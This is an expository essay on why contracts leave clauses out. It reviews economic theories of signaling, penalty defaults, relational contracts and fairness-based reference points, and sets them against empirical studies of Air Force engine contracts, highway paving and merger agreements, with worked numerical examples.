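Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, studied a principal who proposes a contract to an agent and knows more than he does about her own prospects. She dislikes risk, while he cares only about average outcomes, so both could gain if he took on some of her risk for a price. But he has to infer what she knows from the contract she proposes. Spier proved that if clauses cost something to draft or enforce, this private information makes contracts more incomplete than they would be if both sides knew the same things.

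Suppose a festival organizer hires a large catering company. She would like the fee to fall by $3,500 if her main sponsor withdraws, and she would pay extra at the start for this protection. A low-risk organizer's sponsor has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing, and a high-risk organizer's sponsor has a 30 percent chance. Each organizer knows her own risk, but the caterer doesn't. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Spier.

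The clause costs the caterer an average of $350 with a low-risk organizer and $1,050 with a high-risk one. Suppose that at these prices, the protection leaves a low-risk organizer $100 better off and a high-risk organizer $200 better off, before the $50 cost of writing the clause. If the caterer knows each organizer's risk, both kinds will include it.

If the caterer can't tell low-risk organizers from high-risk ones, it can't offer the clause for $350, because high-risk organizers would ask for it too and save $700. A low-risk organizer has to ask for something a high-risk one would not want to copy. She could ask for a fee reduction of only $700, and the caterer would charge her $70 for it. Suppose this smaller reduction gives either kind of organizer 30 percent of the benefit of full protection.

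A high-risk organizer who copied this request would get a benefit of $60. She would also pay $140 less than the $210 it costs the caterer to give her the reduced clause. Her total gain would be $200, the same as she gets by paying $1,050 for the full clause, so she has no reason to copy. She would have a reason if the fee reduction were any larger.

The reduced clause is worth only $30 to the low-risk organizer, but it still costs $50 to write, so she writes no clause at all. For her, the result depends on the cost of writing as follows:

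| Cost of writing either clause | Both sides know her risk | Only she knows her risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 | Full clause | Reduced clause |
| $30 to $100 | Full clause | No clause |
| More than $100 | No clause | No clause |

High-risk organizers still pay for the full clause when it costs $50 to write, so the caterer can infer that an organizer who leaves it out is low-risk. This is how incompleteness can act as a signal in Spier's model.

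The cost may also come later, in proving that the sponsor withdrew. If drafting is free but proof costs $500, a low-risk organizer can expect to spend $50 on it on average, so she again leaves the clause out. Having the caterer make the proposal wouldn't help either, because if it offered both clauses, an organizer's choice between them would reveal as much as a request.

### Why the clause might disappear completely

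Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart object that private information usually distorts a clause without removing it. They cite a 1976 model of insurance by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which high-risk customers buy full insurance and low-risk customers buy some, but less than they would like. In the festival example, too, the contract still includes a clause if writing it costs less than $30. Spier therefore needs a writing or enforcement cost to explain why a clause is missing. Private information lowers the cost at which the clause is left out, from $100 to $30 in the example, but a bank that can draft a clause for a few cents per loan would still include one.

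*The Insurance is the Lemon* (Hartman-Glaser and Hébert, 2019) presents a model without such a cost. Its main example is the mortgage. Economists have often proposed loans that protect homeowners by reducing their payments when an index of local house prices falls. Loans in which the lender shares in changes in a home's value are legal in the United States, and Stanford University makes them to its faculty, but they are rare.

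In the model, lenders know how well the index tracks the house prices that matter to the borrower, and she doesn't. They know no more than she does about where house prices are heading.

In their simplest example, with the figures multiplied by 300, several lenders compete to lend a borrower $300. Good and bad times are equally likely. An extra dollar is worth 50 cents to her in good times and $1.50 in bad times. Lenders dislike risk less, so a dollar is worth 75 cents to them in good times and $1.25 in bad times. The index either tracks good and bad times perfectly or is unrelated to them.

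A lender can ask for $300 whatever happens, or for $800 if the index indicates good times and nothing otherwise. The average repayment on the indexed loan is $400, so the borrower pays a premium of $100. Valuing each dollar by when it changes hands gives these results:

| | Fixed loan | Indexed loan, accurate index | Indexed loan, useless index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the borrower | $300 | $200 | $400 |
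| Lender's profit | $0 | $0 | $100 |

If the index is accurate, the premium only compensates the lender for receiving nothing in bad times. If the index is useless, the lender is as likely to receive the $800 in bad times as in good ones, so the premium is pure profit. A lender therefore has more reason to propose the indexed loan when the index doesn't protect the borrower.

Suppose every lender offers a fixed loan, and then one proposes an indexed loan. The borrower can reasonably suspect that the index is useless. If she thinks this is more likely than not, she should take a fixed loan from someone else. Lenders who expect this have nothing to gain from proposing an indexed loan, even though drafting it is free. George Akerlof described how markets break down when buyers fear getting a "lemon", such as a bad used car. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert compare their model to his, because the insurance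 that the index offers may be a lemon too.

But the model also has an equilibrium in which every lender offers the indexed loan if the index is accurate and the fixed loan if it isn't. The borrower can then judge the index by comparing offers, and no lender can mislead her alone. The model therefore shows that a useful clause can be missing, but it doesn't predict when. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert consider this an advantage, because mortgages differ between countries in ways that are hard to explain with economic conditions.

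Under the paper's assumptions, the equilibrium without indexed loans disappears if everyone knows that the index is accurate and the lenders' only advantage is better forecasts of house prices. It also disappears if lenders don't need a premium to take on the risk.

### Default rules that make a party speak

A party can also hide what it knows by saying nothing and relying on the default rule. It may do this even when revealing the information would increase the total gain from the contract, because revealing it would reduce its own share. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner described this in a 1989 article on filling gaps in contracts, and developed the argument further in *Strategic contractual inefficiency and the optimal choice of legal rules* (1992).

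One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because a carrier would not ordinarily expect a delay to stop a mill. A mill owner who wants protection against such a loss therefore has to tell the carrier about the risk.

To see why this can help, suppose a late parcel costs most of a courier's customers $100 but costs one customer in a hundred $10,000. Five percent of parcels are late, and the courier can spend $50 on extra care for a parcel to cut its chance of being late to 1 percent. That saves the customer an average of $400 on a valuable parcel but only $4 on an ordinary one.

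If the default rule makes the courier pay for the whole loss, a customer with a valuable parcel has full protection at the ordinary price, so she doesn't mention its value. The courier then can't tell which parcels need extra care. Giving it to all of them would cost $50 per parcel and save about $8, so the courier gives it to none.

If the default rule limits damages to $100, the same customer faces an average uncovered loss of $495. Full protection, including extra care, would cost the courier $145 more. She now has a reason to ask for it, and any extra charge between $145 and $495 leaves both of them better off.

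Ayres and Gertner call a rule that works this way a penalty default. Other defaults fill gaps as most parties want, but a penalty default may be a rule that no parties would choose for themselves. For example, American sales law fills in a missing price but generally, in effect, treats a missing quantity as zero. No parties would want that result, so the rule makes them state the quantity, which they know better than a court does.

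A penalty default doesn't always work. If the courier has no close competitor, it may respond to the customer's news by raising its basic price as well. If she expects to pay $600 more in total, she will keep quiet and risk losing $495.

Small contracting costs can also reverse the effect of a rule. Under full liability, the courier pays about $10 in damages on the average parcel, but it would pay only $5 on an ordinary parcel if the customer accepted a $100 limit. It could offer a $5 discount to anyone who ticks a box accepting the limit. If the discount is worth more to customers than the time and trouble of ticking the box, those with ordinary parcels will tick it, and the courier will know that the remaining parcels are valuable. If the discount is worth less than the trouble, nobody will tick the box and the courier will learn nothing. Ayres (2003) points out that the best legal rule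 in his model with Gertner can depend on such small differences in contracting costs.

### Limiting what a party can promise

Sometimes it is better to stop the informed party from signaling. *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (Aghion and Hermalin, 1990) considers an entrepreneur who knows whether her project is good or bad and an investor who doesn't. She can signal a good project by promising the investor a large payment if the project fails, because this promise costs less on average when failure is unlikely. But a good project can still fail, and she may then lose her house.

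Suppose an entrepreneur needs $100,000. Nine projects in ten are good, and these have a 10 percent chance of failing, while bad ones have a 40 percent chance. A promise to pay $40,000 if the project fails is just enough to show that a project is good, because the owner of a bad one would find the promise too risky to make. The owner of a good project then pays the investor $100,000 on average. Suppose the risk to her savings is as bad for her as paying another $5,000.

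If the law forbids such promises, the investor has to treat all projects alike and needs about $115,000 from each one that succeeds. The owner of a good project now pays about $103,400 on average and doesn't risk her savings, so she is better off. The owner of a bad project pays about $69,000 on average instead of $100,000, and the investor still breaks even.

The owner of a good project can't get this result by leaving out the promise. As long as others can make it, the investor will take its absence as evidence of a bad project. For the same reason, Aghion and Hermalin argue that debtors should not be able to waive the laws that protect some of their property from creditors. Owners of good projects would waive the protection to show that their projects are good, and the benefit would disappear.

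Such a law can also do harm. If only half the projects were good, the investor would need about $133,000 from each success. The owner of a good project would then pay $120,000 on average, so she would rather risk her savings.

Aghion and Hermalin apply the argument to laws that limit damages for breach of contract, since a seller might otherwise promise excessive damages to show that she is reliable. They also apply it to laws that require employers to provide benefits such as maternity leave. A job applicant who asks for leave may suggest that she plans to use it, but she doesn't have to ask if every contract must include it.

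### Events that neither side knows more about

A party might plausibly leave out a clause about its own health, customers or plans because proposing it would reveal private information. That reason is much less plausible for the financial crises and pandemics that Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find missing from contracts. They ask what one party could know that the other doesn't about the chances of a global crisis. A borrower who proposes a clause about a pandemic does not seem to have inside knowledge that one is coming.

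A restaurant owner who insists on lower loan payments during a pandemic may reveal how badly one would hurt her, and the bank may wonder how much cash she has. If the bank includes the clause in its standard form, she doesn't have to ask for it. The bank might then attract more borrowers with little cash, though it can check their accounts before it lends.

Hartman-Glaser and Hébert's argument works better for debts linked to an economic index than for a clause that reduces payments while a government order keeps restaurants closed. A bank with records of thousands of loans may know how closely the unemployment rate follows its borrowers' troubles, while a borrower has only her own experience. But a restaurant owner knows at least as well as the bank what closing would do to her income. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also mention that raising a bad outcome may damage trust even when it gives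 neither side any new information about the risk.

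## How added clauses affect trust and later bargaining

A buyer who asks for a clause on late delivery may seem not to trust the supplier. In interviews for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963), some American manufacturers gave this as a reason for keeping contracts short. Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

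### What manufacturers planned for

Macaulay distinguished four things that parties can plan: what each side will do, what happens if a contingency arises, what happens if someone performs badly, and whether a court could enforce the agreement. He concluded that the manufacturers probably took the most care over the first and the least over the last.

The companies wrote detailed contracts for large and unusual deals. For ordinary orders, most used forms with standard terms printed on the back. The buyer's form often conflicted with the seller's, and usually nobody read either. One packaging company checked its orders from a few days in each of four years. In 60 to 75 percent of them, the parties had not agreed on terms or had no binding contract, even though the company could not resell packaging printed with a customer's design.

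Custom often mattered more than the law. A buyer who cancels an order legally owes the seller's lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

The manufacturers could rely on custom because they had other ways to protect themselves. A supplier who wanted more orders had a reason to fix problems, and purchasing agents gossiped about suppliers who didn't. Some buyers ordered the same part from two suppliers so that one failure would not stop the assembly line. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went to trial.

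Some thought a detailed contract could do harm. Negotiating over remote events delays a sale and may lose it. A supplier with a detailed contract may do only what it says, and may expect the buyer to do the same. Even so, Macaulay found that companies planned carefully when the work was complex and long, or when a failure could be very costly.

Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that the choice of companies might have biased it. He also noted that some business people left things out because they did not appreciate the risk. Braham (2000) later reviewed the claim critically in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business Re-examined*. Macaulay replied, in comments published in *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, that Braham had misunderstood the argument and that many researchers had found something similar in very different places.

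### How a better contract can weaken a promise

In economics, a relational contract is an understanding that the parties keep because they value their continuing relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Such parties may write short contracts because, as Tirole argues, partners who trust each other need to search less for contingencies. They may also do so because a formal term can reduce what a party loses by breaking an informal promise.

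*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies this problem in employment. Formal bonuses depend on things a court can check, so they can encourage poor work, as a bonus for fast repairs does. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece but also gave them a bonus based on managers' opinions of their cooperation and dependability. The bonus made up half of a worker's pay in a typical year.

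A court can't judge whether a worker was cooperative enough, so if a firm promises her a bonus for cooperation, she has to trust it to pay. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 a year, and the firm earns $30,000 a year from her after paying it. If the firm breaks its promise, nobody will trust it again. It will have to rely on a formal bonus for sales, and will earn only $20,000 a year.

By breaking its promise, the firm would save $10,000 now and lose $10,000 in every later year. If it discounts future profits at 20 percent a year, those later losses are equivalent to losing $50,000 today, so the firm keeps its promise.

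Now suppose a better measure of sales raises the profit the firm could earn with the formal bonus alone to $29,000, but adds nothing to profit while the worker trusts the firm. Breaking the promise would then cost the firm only $1,000 a year, which is worth $5,000 today, so it would withhold the promised $10,000. The worker expects this and stops making the extra effort. The better measure therefore reduces the firm's profit from $30,000 to $29,000.

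A better measure can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the formal bonus alone would lose money, so a firm that broke its promise would have to close the job and earn nothing. If the job brings in $1,000 a year with trust, the firm would rather break a $10,000 promise. If a better measure raises this to $3,000 a year, the relationship is worth $15,000 to the firm, so it keeps the promise. Baker and colleagues find that formal terms can replace informal ones or strengthen them, depending on how much the firm would earn after breaking its promise.

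### Leaving one matter open to control another

Parties may also leave out a term so that one of them stays free to reward or punish the other. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) show in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that if a court can't verify some of what the parties do, it is often best to leave other things unspecified, even though the court could verify them.

Suppose a café buys coffee from a roaster at a fixed price. The roaster makes $5 on a kilogram of good beans and $8 on a kilogram of poor ones, and the café can't prove the difference in taste in court. If the contract requires the café to buy 100 kilograms a month, the roaster earns $500 from good beans and $800 from poor ones, so he sends poor ones.

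If the contract sets only the price, the café can taste a sample before deciding how much to order. Suppose it would order 100 kilograms of good beans but only 40 of poor ones. The roaster would earn $500 from good beans and $320 from poor ones, so he sends good ones. The parties could easily have fixed the quantity too, but then the café would have lost its only way to insist on quality.

Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, tested a related idea in the laboratory. Buyers offered contracts to sellers, who chose the quality of a good, and a computer acted as the court. Including a term cost nothing. In one version the computer could enforce any level of quality, and in another only some levels, much as a court might be able to tell whether a product is defective but not how good it is.

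When the computer could enforce any quality, 81 percent of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half reached the ideal quality. When it could enforce only some levels, the choice of contract depended on how likely the buyer and seller were to trade again. If they had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, about 65 percent of trades used contracts that left out quality terms the computer could have enforced, but if the chance was 50 percent, most trades still used complete contracts.

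Many buyers with incomplete contracts promised a bonus for good quality that they could later choose not to pay. Sellers tended to reject offers with very large bonuses, and on average they were right to, because buyers often failed to pay them. If the bonus was too small, sellers supplied poor quality. When repeat trade was less likely, incomplete contracts did no better than complete ones and exposed both sides to more uncertainty.

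### When a clause changes what people feel entitled to

In these examples, people omit a term because of how it would affect incentives. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggest instead that people may omit a clause because it would give them something to argue about. In an earlier version of their paper, they use the example of a nanny who works on weekdays for $15 an hour.

Her employers may get stuck in traffic, so they consider promising her $30 an hour when they are late. This would prevent an argument about late evenings. But if they later ask her to work on a Saturday, she may think the right rate is $30, while they think it is $15. If they would otherwise have agreed easily on a fair rate for Saturday, it may be better to leave lateness out of the contract.

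The late fee has become a reference point, an outcome that a party uses to judge what it is entitled to. The theory assumes that a party that gets less feels aggrieved and responds by shading, which means performing worse while keeping to the letter of the agreement. For example, the nanny might stop tidying up before she leaves.

Hart and Moore introduced this idea in 2008, but they assumed that each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows in the event that occurs. Under that assumption, a clause for one event doesn't affect what the parties expect in another. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart changed this assumption and allowed the parties to renegotiate.

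Suppose a printer agrees to produce a catalogue, and the client later wants a translated edition that the contract doesn't mention. The edition is worth $5,000 to her and costs him $4,000 to produce, so a price of $4,500 splits the gain equally. If both think an equal split is fair, neither feels aggrieved at that price.

But people tend to judge fairness in their own favor. If each feels entitled to 60 percent of the gain, the printer expects $4,600 and the client expects to pay $4,400. They settle on $4,500, and each feels cheated of $100. If every dollar of grievance leads to shading that costs the other party 50 cents, together they lose $100.

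In general, each party feels entitled to ½(1 + *β*) of the gain *G*, where *β* is zero if both favour an equal split and close to one if each wants nearly everything. If each dollar of grievance costs the other party *θ* dollars, the total loss is *θβG*. In the example, *β* is 0.2 and *θ* is 0.5.

### A clause that covers very different events

Suppose the contract also has a clause that sets a price of $1,600 for any last-minute change to the catalogue. A minor change costs the printer $800 and is worth $1,200 to the client, while a major one costs $2,000 and is worth $2,400. The clause prevents arguments about these changes, but it can cause one about the translated edition, even if both parties believe in equal splits.

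The printer compares the translated edition with a minor change, on which he makes $800. The gain from the edition is $600 larger, so he adds half the difference and expects to make $1,100. That would require a price of $5,100, but he knows the client won't pay more than the $5,000 the edition is worth, so he feels entitled to $5,000.

The client thinks of a major change, on which the printer loses $400. Adding $300 still leaves him with a loss of $100, so the price would be $3,900. She knows he won't work below cost, so she feels entitled to pay $4,000. They are now $1,000 apart, but without the clause they would have agreed on $4,500 at once. A different price for last-minute changes could reduce the gap to $500, but no price would eliminate it.

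The problem with the "last-minute change" clause is that it covers situations with very different costs, and each party can pick the situation that suits it, even if both parties know exactly when the clause applies. The same could be true of a clause tied to the unemployment rate, which is easy to measure but can mean different things for different workers.

### A clause that covers one event

A clause for one precisely defined event can also cause trouble if much more is at stake in that event than in others. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart give an example that fits the printer if we read their figures as hundreds of dollars.

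Suppose the contract does set a price for the translated edition, but the client instead wants a new cover, which the contract doesn't mention. The cover is worth $1,000 to her and costs the printer $600, and each feels entitled to 60 percent of any gain.

Without a clause about the translated edition, the printer expects $840 for the cover and the client expects to pay $760. With one that sets the price at $4,500, each would make $500 from the edition. The gain from the cover is $600 smaller. The printer thinks he should bear only 40 percent of this difference, so he expects to make $260. The client thinks he should bear 60 percent, so she expects him to make $140. They are therefore further apart:

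| Contract | Price the printer expects for the cover | Price the client expects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the translated edition | $840 | $760 | $80 |
| Edition worth $5,000, priced at $4,500 | $860 | $740 | $120 |
| Edition worth $4,600, priced at $4,300 | $840 | $760 | $80 |

No price for the $5,000 edition would bring the difference below $120. But if the edition is worth only $4,600, any price between $4,280 and $4,320 won't make the argument worse. At $4,300, comparing the cover with the edition would lead the printer to expect $820 and the client $780. Each can ask for more by ignoring the edition, so the clause has no effect.

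A precise clause with a suitable price therefore does no harm if the gain in the event it leaves out is at least half the gain in the event it names. If the named event has the smaller gain, a price that splits that gain equally also avoids trouble in the other event.

A clause that makes one argument worse may still be worth including. With the $5,000 edition, the clause prevents a $100 loss from shading when the client wants the edition, and adds a $20 loss when she wants a cover. The parties should leave it out only if she is more than five times as likely to want the cover as the edition.

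### When leaving the clause out is better

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that a clause covering a range of situations does more harm than good if the parties have very similar views about a fair split, because they would have renegotiated smoothly without it. The clause is also harmful if the event it covers is unlikely but includes very different situations, because it rarely prevents an argument but can complicate many others.

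If each party wants nearly the whole gain, renegotiation is already about as bad as it can be, so the parties should cover whatever events they can in the contract. They should also include a precise clause if the gains in other events are not much smaller.

This may explain why companies often use general language. Many agreements to buy a company let the buyer withdraw if the seller suffers a "material adverse change". If the agreement listed specific disasters instead, the parties could end up arguing about one that isn't on the list. The seller could say that they would have listed it if they had meant to include it, while the buyer could say that it is just like the ones they listed.

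The theory also predicts that contracts become less detailed as the parties get to know each other and their views of fairness converge. The signalling theory instead predicts less detail at the start of a relationship, when a party has most reason to signal good private information. But Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart acknowledge that parties who expect to become friendlier might allow for this from the beginning, which would complicate the prediction.

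The theory may explain why contracts omit pandemics, since a pandemic clause could cover anything from a short closure to two years of disruption. It is less convincing if lenders and borrowers can define several levels of severity and set a payment for each. The two economists also say they have no very good answer to what makes people's views of a fair split similar. Unless someone can measure that similarity separately, it is easy to explain a missing clause by assuming the parties agreed about fairness.

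### Experiments on grievance and trust

Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested part of the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points: Experimental Evidence* (2011). Buyers and sellers traded under contracts that either fixed the price or set a range from which the buyer later chose. The range allowed trade even if the seller's costs rose. After learning the price, the seller could supply normal or low quality. Low quality cost her slightly more, so she had no financial reason to choose it.

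Sellers chose low quality much more often when the contract set a price range rather than a fixed price. They seemed to accept a fixed price that had come from competition, but to resent a buyer who could have paid more and didn't. This result supports the idea that contracts affect what people feel entitled to, and that people will pay to punish someone who disappoints them. It isn't a test of whether a clause for one event causes arguments about another.

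Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also assume that renegotiating over an extra does not make the parties reconsider whether the original contract was fair. They cite a 2015 experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder that is consistent with this assumption.

In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied whether contracts prevent trust from developing. They had people repeatedly decide whether to trust a partner. Some pairs could make binding contracts and others could make only non-binding ones. People with binding contracts tended to attribute their partner's cooperation to the contract, so they trusted the partner less when they could no longer use one. People with non-binding contracts were more likely to conclude that the partner was trustworthy.

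Eileen Chou, Nir Halevy and colleagues compared more and less specific contract wording in nine field and laboratory experiments (*The Goldilocks Contract*, 2017). Less specific contracts made people more persistent, creative and cooperative, apparently because they felt freer. These benefits appeared only if the contract still gave people enough structure, and only when the less specific wording was in legal clauses that control behaviour, not in technical clauses that explain how to do the work.

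Most of these studies involve short tasks with small stakes. They show that a clause can affect motivation and trust, but a company that spends millions on a supplier may have stronger reasons to want a detailed contract.

### Detailed contracts between partners who trust each other

For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers about information services their companies bought from outside suppliers. Here, by contrast, companies with more customized contracts also reported cooperating and sharing information more with the supplier. Managers were more satisfied with the results when they had both a customized contract and a cooperative relationship.

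A survey like this can't show that detailed contracts create trust, because companies may put more effort into both the contract and the relationship when a project is important. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that formal detail generally drives out cooperation.

Interviews with 30 California businesses suggest why the two might go together. Hadfield and Bozovic, in *Scaffolding* (2016), asked 12 small businesses that did not consider themselves innovative about an important customer or supplier. Their answers were much like those of Macaulay's manufacturers. A clothing maker's order form, for example, did not allow cancellation, but he let customers cancel if he had not gone far with the work.

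The other 18 businesses described relationships that helped them innovate, such as developing a product with another firm. They wrote detailed contracts, usually with lawyers, and often referred back to them. But they did not expect to go to court either. An executive at a consumer electronics company said he cited contracts all the time, although neither side intended to use one in litigation.

Hadfield and Bozovic argue that these firms needed the contract to agree on what counted as breaking a promise. A candy maker and its supplier can rely on trade customs for this, but two firms inventing a new product have none. Each can threaten to end the relationship if the other breaks a promise, but the threat works only if both know what counts as breaking one. The contract and the lawyers' advice help them agree on this.

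The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some of the firms because they expected them to be innovative. The non-innovators were all small companies, so size may explain part of the difference. But other work on innovation suggests a similar pattern. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009), in *Contracting for Innovation*, describe firms that "braid" formal and informal terms when they develop products together. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* presents evidence that firms in highly innovative markets use formal contracts more as they become more connected. Its explanation is that connections also let technical secrets leak.

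The effect of detail on trust therefore seems to depend partly on what the detail is for. Specifying for an engineer which tests a chip must pass can prevent a misunderstanding, but she may take a penalty for every late email as a sign that nobody trusts her to answer.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

If disagreements about fairness make renegotiation costly, parties could try to settle them before they sign. David Frydlinger and Oliver Hart develop this idea in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness: The Role of Guiding Principles* (2022). They had described it earlier with Kate Vitasek in *A New Approach to Contracts* (2019). They recommend a formal relational contract, which states principles such as honesty, loyalty and equity that the parties will follow whenever they renegotiate.

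Writing the word "equity" into a contract does little by itself. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart explain that contracts based on such principles depend on long discussions beforehand, in which the parties develop a shared view of what the principles require.

Suppose the printer and client expect to renegotiate ten times, with a gain of $1,000 each time. If each feels entitled to 60 percent of it, they can expect to lose $1,000 in total from shading. If discussing what is fair lowers this to 55 percent, they lose only $500. The discussion is worth up to $500 to them, and unlike a clause about translated editions, it also helps with requests that neither has thought of.

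People can agree on a principle and still apply it in their own favour. If the cost of paper doubles, the printer may think equity requires a higher price, while the client thinks it requires the printer to keep to the agreed one. Discussing the principle helps only if it brings their views closer on cases like this. Frydlinger and Hart support their argument with case studies as well as theory, but companies willing to spend weeks discussing loyalty and honesty might have got on better than most anyway.

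## Checking the theories against real contracts

Each explanation for missing clauses predicts which contracts should be more detailed, so researchers can check it against signed contracts. If parties leave clauses out to save the cost of writing them, they should write more when the events are likely, the stakes are high or they can reuse the wording, and less when the work is so complex that describing what might happen is expensive. If they fear hold-up, they should settle more in advance with a partner they distrust.

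The explanations differ most about parties who deal with each other repeatedly:

| Explanation | What should happen to detail as the parties gain experience |
|---|---|
| Writing costs, with clauses added as the need appears | It rises |
| Private information | It rises, because each side has less left to reveal |
| Search costs | It falls, if the parties come to trust each other |
| Arguments about fairness | It falls, as their views of a fair split converge |
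| Copying old documents | It stays the same until somebody changes the document |

These predictions are hard to test because contract detail has no natural unit. Researchers have graded how firmly a contract fixes the price, counted its pages, and checked for one particular clause, and these measures don't always increase together.

### Engines for the Air Force

In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (1993), Crocker and Reynolds studied how the US Air Force priced the aircraft engines it bought. They argue that a more complete contract leaves less room for opportunism later but costs more to design. They conclude that the parties chose how much to leave open to keep the total cost low.

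Kenneth Reynolds had already examined such contracts in *Relational Contract* (1989), a doctoral thesis that Keith Crocker supervised. He spent 81 days at an Air Force installation reading 13 contracts and about 1,500 modifications to them. The contracts covered two interchangeable engines from rival manufacturers and included 44 purchases or options to purchase between 1970 and 1987.

He graded each price from 1 to 9 by how much of it the parties had settled at the start. A firm fixed price gets a 9. An incentive price, under which the two sides share any overrun, gets a lower grade. In one of his examples, the target cost is $100,000, the target profit is $15,000, and the government bears 60 percent of an overrun until the total price reaches $125,000. If the work costs $110,000, the manufacturer's profit falls to $11,000 and the government pays $121,000. At grade 1, the parties can renegotiate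 even the targets.

Reynolds then compared the grades with the time until delivery, the number of engineering changes the engine needed before the next purchase, and the manufacturer's record of disputes. For the last of these, he counted the cases that the manufacturer, its parent company and its sister companies had taken to a decision in the previous five years. His simplest estimates, after allowing for a steady trend over time, imply these effects:

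| Change | Effect on the price grade |
|---|---|
| One more year until delivery | 0.3 lower |
| 100 more engineering changes | 1.2 lower |
| Ten more disputes | 2.8 higher |

All three results fit the idea that parties leave matters open when they don't know what they will want, and settle them early when they expect trouble from the other side. The dispute result is hard to explain as copying from old forms, because copied terms would not vary with a supplier's record in court.

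However, a firm fixed price is a general term that names no contingencies. The grades therefore show whether the parties fixed the price or left it to later bargaining, but they are weak evidence of how many events the parties thought worth listing.

The evidence on reputation is also weaker than the estimate suggests. The first manufacturer's five-year count never exceeded two cases before 1978, but it had reached 15 by 1986. Anything else that changed in those years could produce a similar pattern, and the estimated effect of disputes falls by almost half once Reynolds allows for the time trend. The Air Force was in a better position to demand firm prices after it brought in the second manufacturer in 1984. Reynolds still finds an effect of disputes when he adjusts for this, but he had only two suppliers to compare. His count also doesn't distinguish between cases a company won and cases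 it lost. The first manufacturer's group won 24 and lost 26, and he could not tell who won the other five.

The results for engineering changes depend more on the method. Delivery dates are themselves part of the negotiation, so Reynolds also used a technique meant to correct for this. With that technique and no time trend, only the dispute record had a clear effect. When he included the trend, the estimated effects of all three factors were again in the direction he expected, though the evidence on engineering changes was weak.

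Prices became firmer by about a third of a grade each year, even after Reynolds allowed for disputes, delivery times and engineering changes. This goes against the prediction that contracts become looser as the parties get to know each other. But the Air Force was learning about the engine as well as the manufacturer, and Reynolds thinks the trend reflects engineers' growing ability to find and fix the engine's faults. A better test would follow partners who already know each other well as they start an unfamiliar project.

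### What it costs to leave a contract open

Whether to plan ahead or wait depends on what it costs to adapt the contract later. Bajari and colleagues estimated this cost for highway paving, where plans often change after the state has chosen a builder. They put it at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. For a $10 million bid, that is $750,000 to $1.4 million.

They inferred this from the bids. A builder who expects delays and arguments over changes bids higher, so the taxpayer pays for some of the trouble in advance. The researchers used a model of how builders compete to separate this increase from ordinary profit, so the estimate depends on how accurate that model is. In an earlier version of the study, the average was about 10 percent. Losses from builders' private information and local market power were far smaller, though economists had given them much more attention.

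The figure supports the assumption in Bajari and Tadelis's theory of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts that changing a fixed-price contract is expensive. It doesn't show that the state should plan roads in more detail, because that depends on how much of the expense better planning would prevent. If a $10 million road has $1 million in adaptation costs, a more careful survey costing $300,000 would be worth paying for only if it prevented more than 30% of those costs. The estimate also doesn't separate the costs of delay, legal work and grudging performance, so it is equally consistent with ordinary haggling and with Hart's theory of shading.

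Studies of fuel contracts that Reynolds reviews also suggest that people plan for these costs. Paul Joskow found that coal buyers and sellers made longer commitments when they had invested more in dealing with each other, as the fear of hold-up would predict. Crocker and Scott Masten found that the longer a natural gas contract ran, the more likely it was to provide for renegotiating the price instead of adjusting it by a formula, which may fit badly fifteen years after it is written.

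Renegotiation also matters to the dispute between Maskin and Tirole and their critics, which was partly about whether parties can commit not to change a contract later. *Testing out Contractual Incompleteness* (Carbonell-Nicolau and Comin, 2005) uses evidence from soccer, and a later version is titled *Testing the Commitment Hypothesis in Contractual Settings*. A test of commitment can help show which theoretical model is realistic, but it can't explain why parties write one event into a contract and leave out another.

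### Why merger agreements have grown

Merger agreements offer a much longer record. *The Architecture of Contract Innovation* mentions a 1930 treatise's model agreement for merging two railroad companies. The agreement was three and a half pages long.

Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, found that agreements to buy public American companies grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1994 and 2014. His sample contained 564 cash deals worth more than $100 million each. The average agreement grew from about 17,000 words to 45,000, and the language became harder to read.

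At least a fifth of the growth, or about 11 of the 53 added pages, consisted of substantive new terms. Some responded to new legal risks, such as stricter accounting laws, more prosecutions for foreign bribery and more shareholder lawsuits. Others dealt with changes in how buyers borrow money for a takeover. According to *Why Are M&A Docs Getting Longer?* (2016), Coates attributes the changes mainly to these legal risks and financing markets, not to lawyers showing off with empty provisions.

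The cost theory predicts this, because a clause becomes more valuable when a new law makes the event it covers more likely or more expensive.

But agreements would also grow if copying became easier. Sawyer (2025) recalls in *Merger Agreements Are Too Long* that the average agreement was about 50 pages when she began practising in 2000, and says that it has since more than doubled. Early in a deal, the team often collects published agreements by the other side, its competitors and its lawyers. It can then assemble a draft from pieces of them, now with the help of AI. Lawyers often add provisions in response to the news. Almost all merger agreements have defined "fraud" since an influential article in 2014, and many now include a statement about sexual misconduct.

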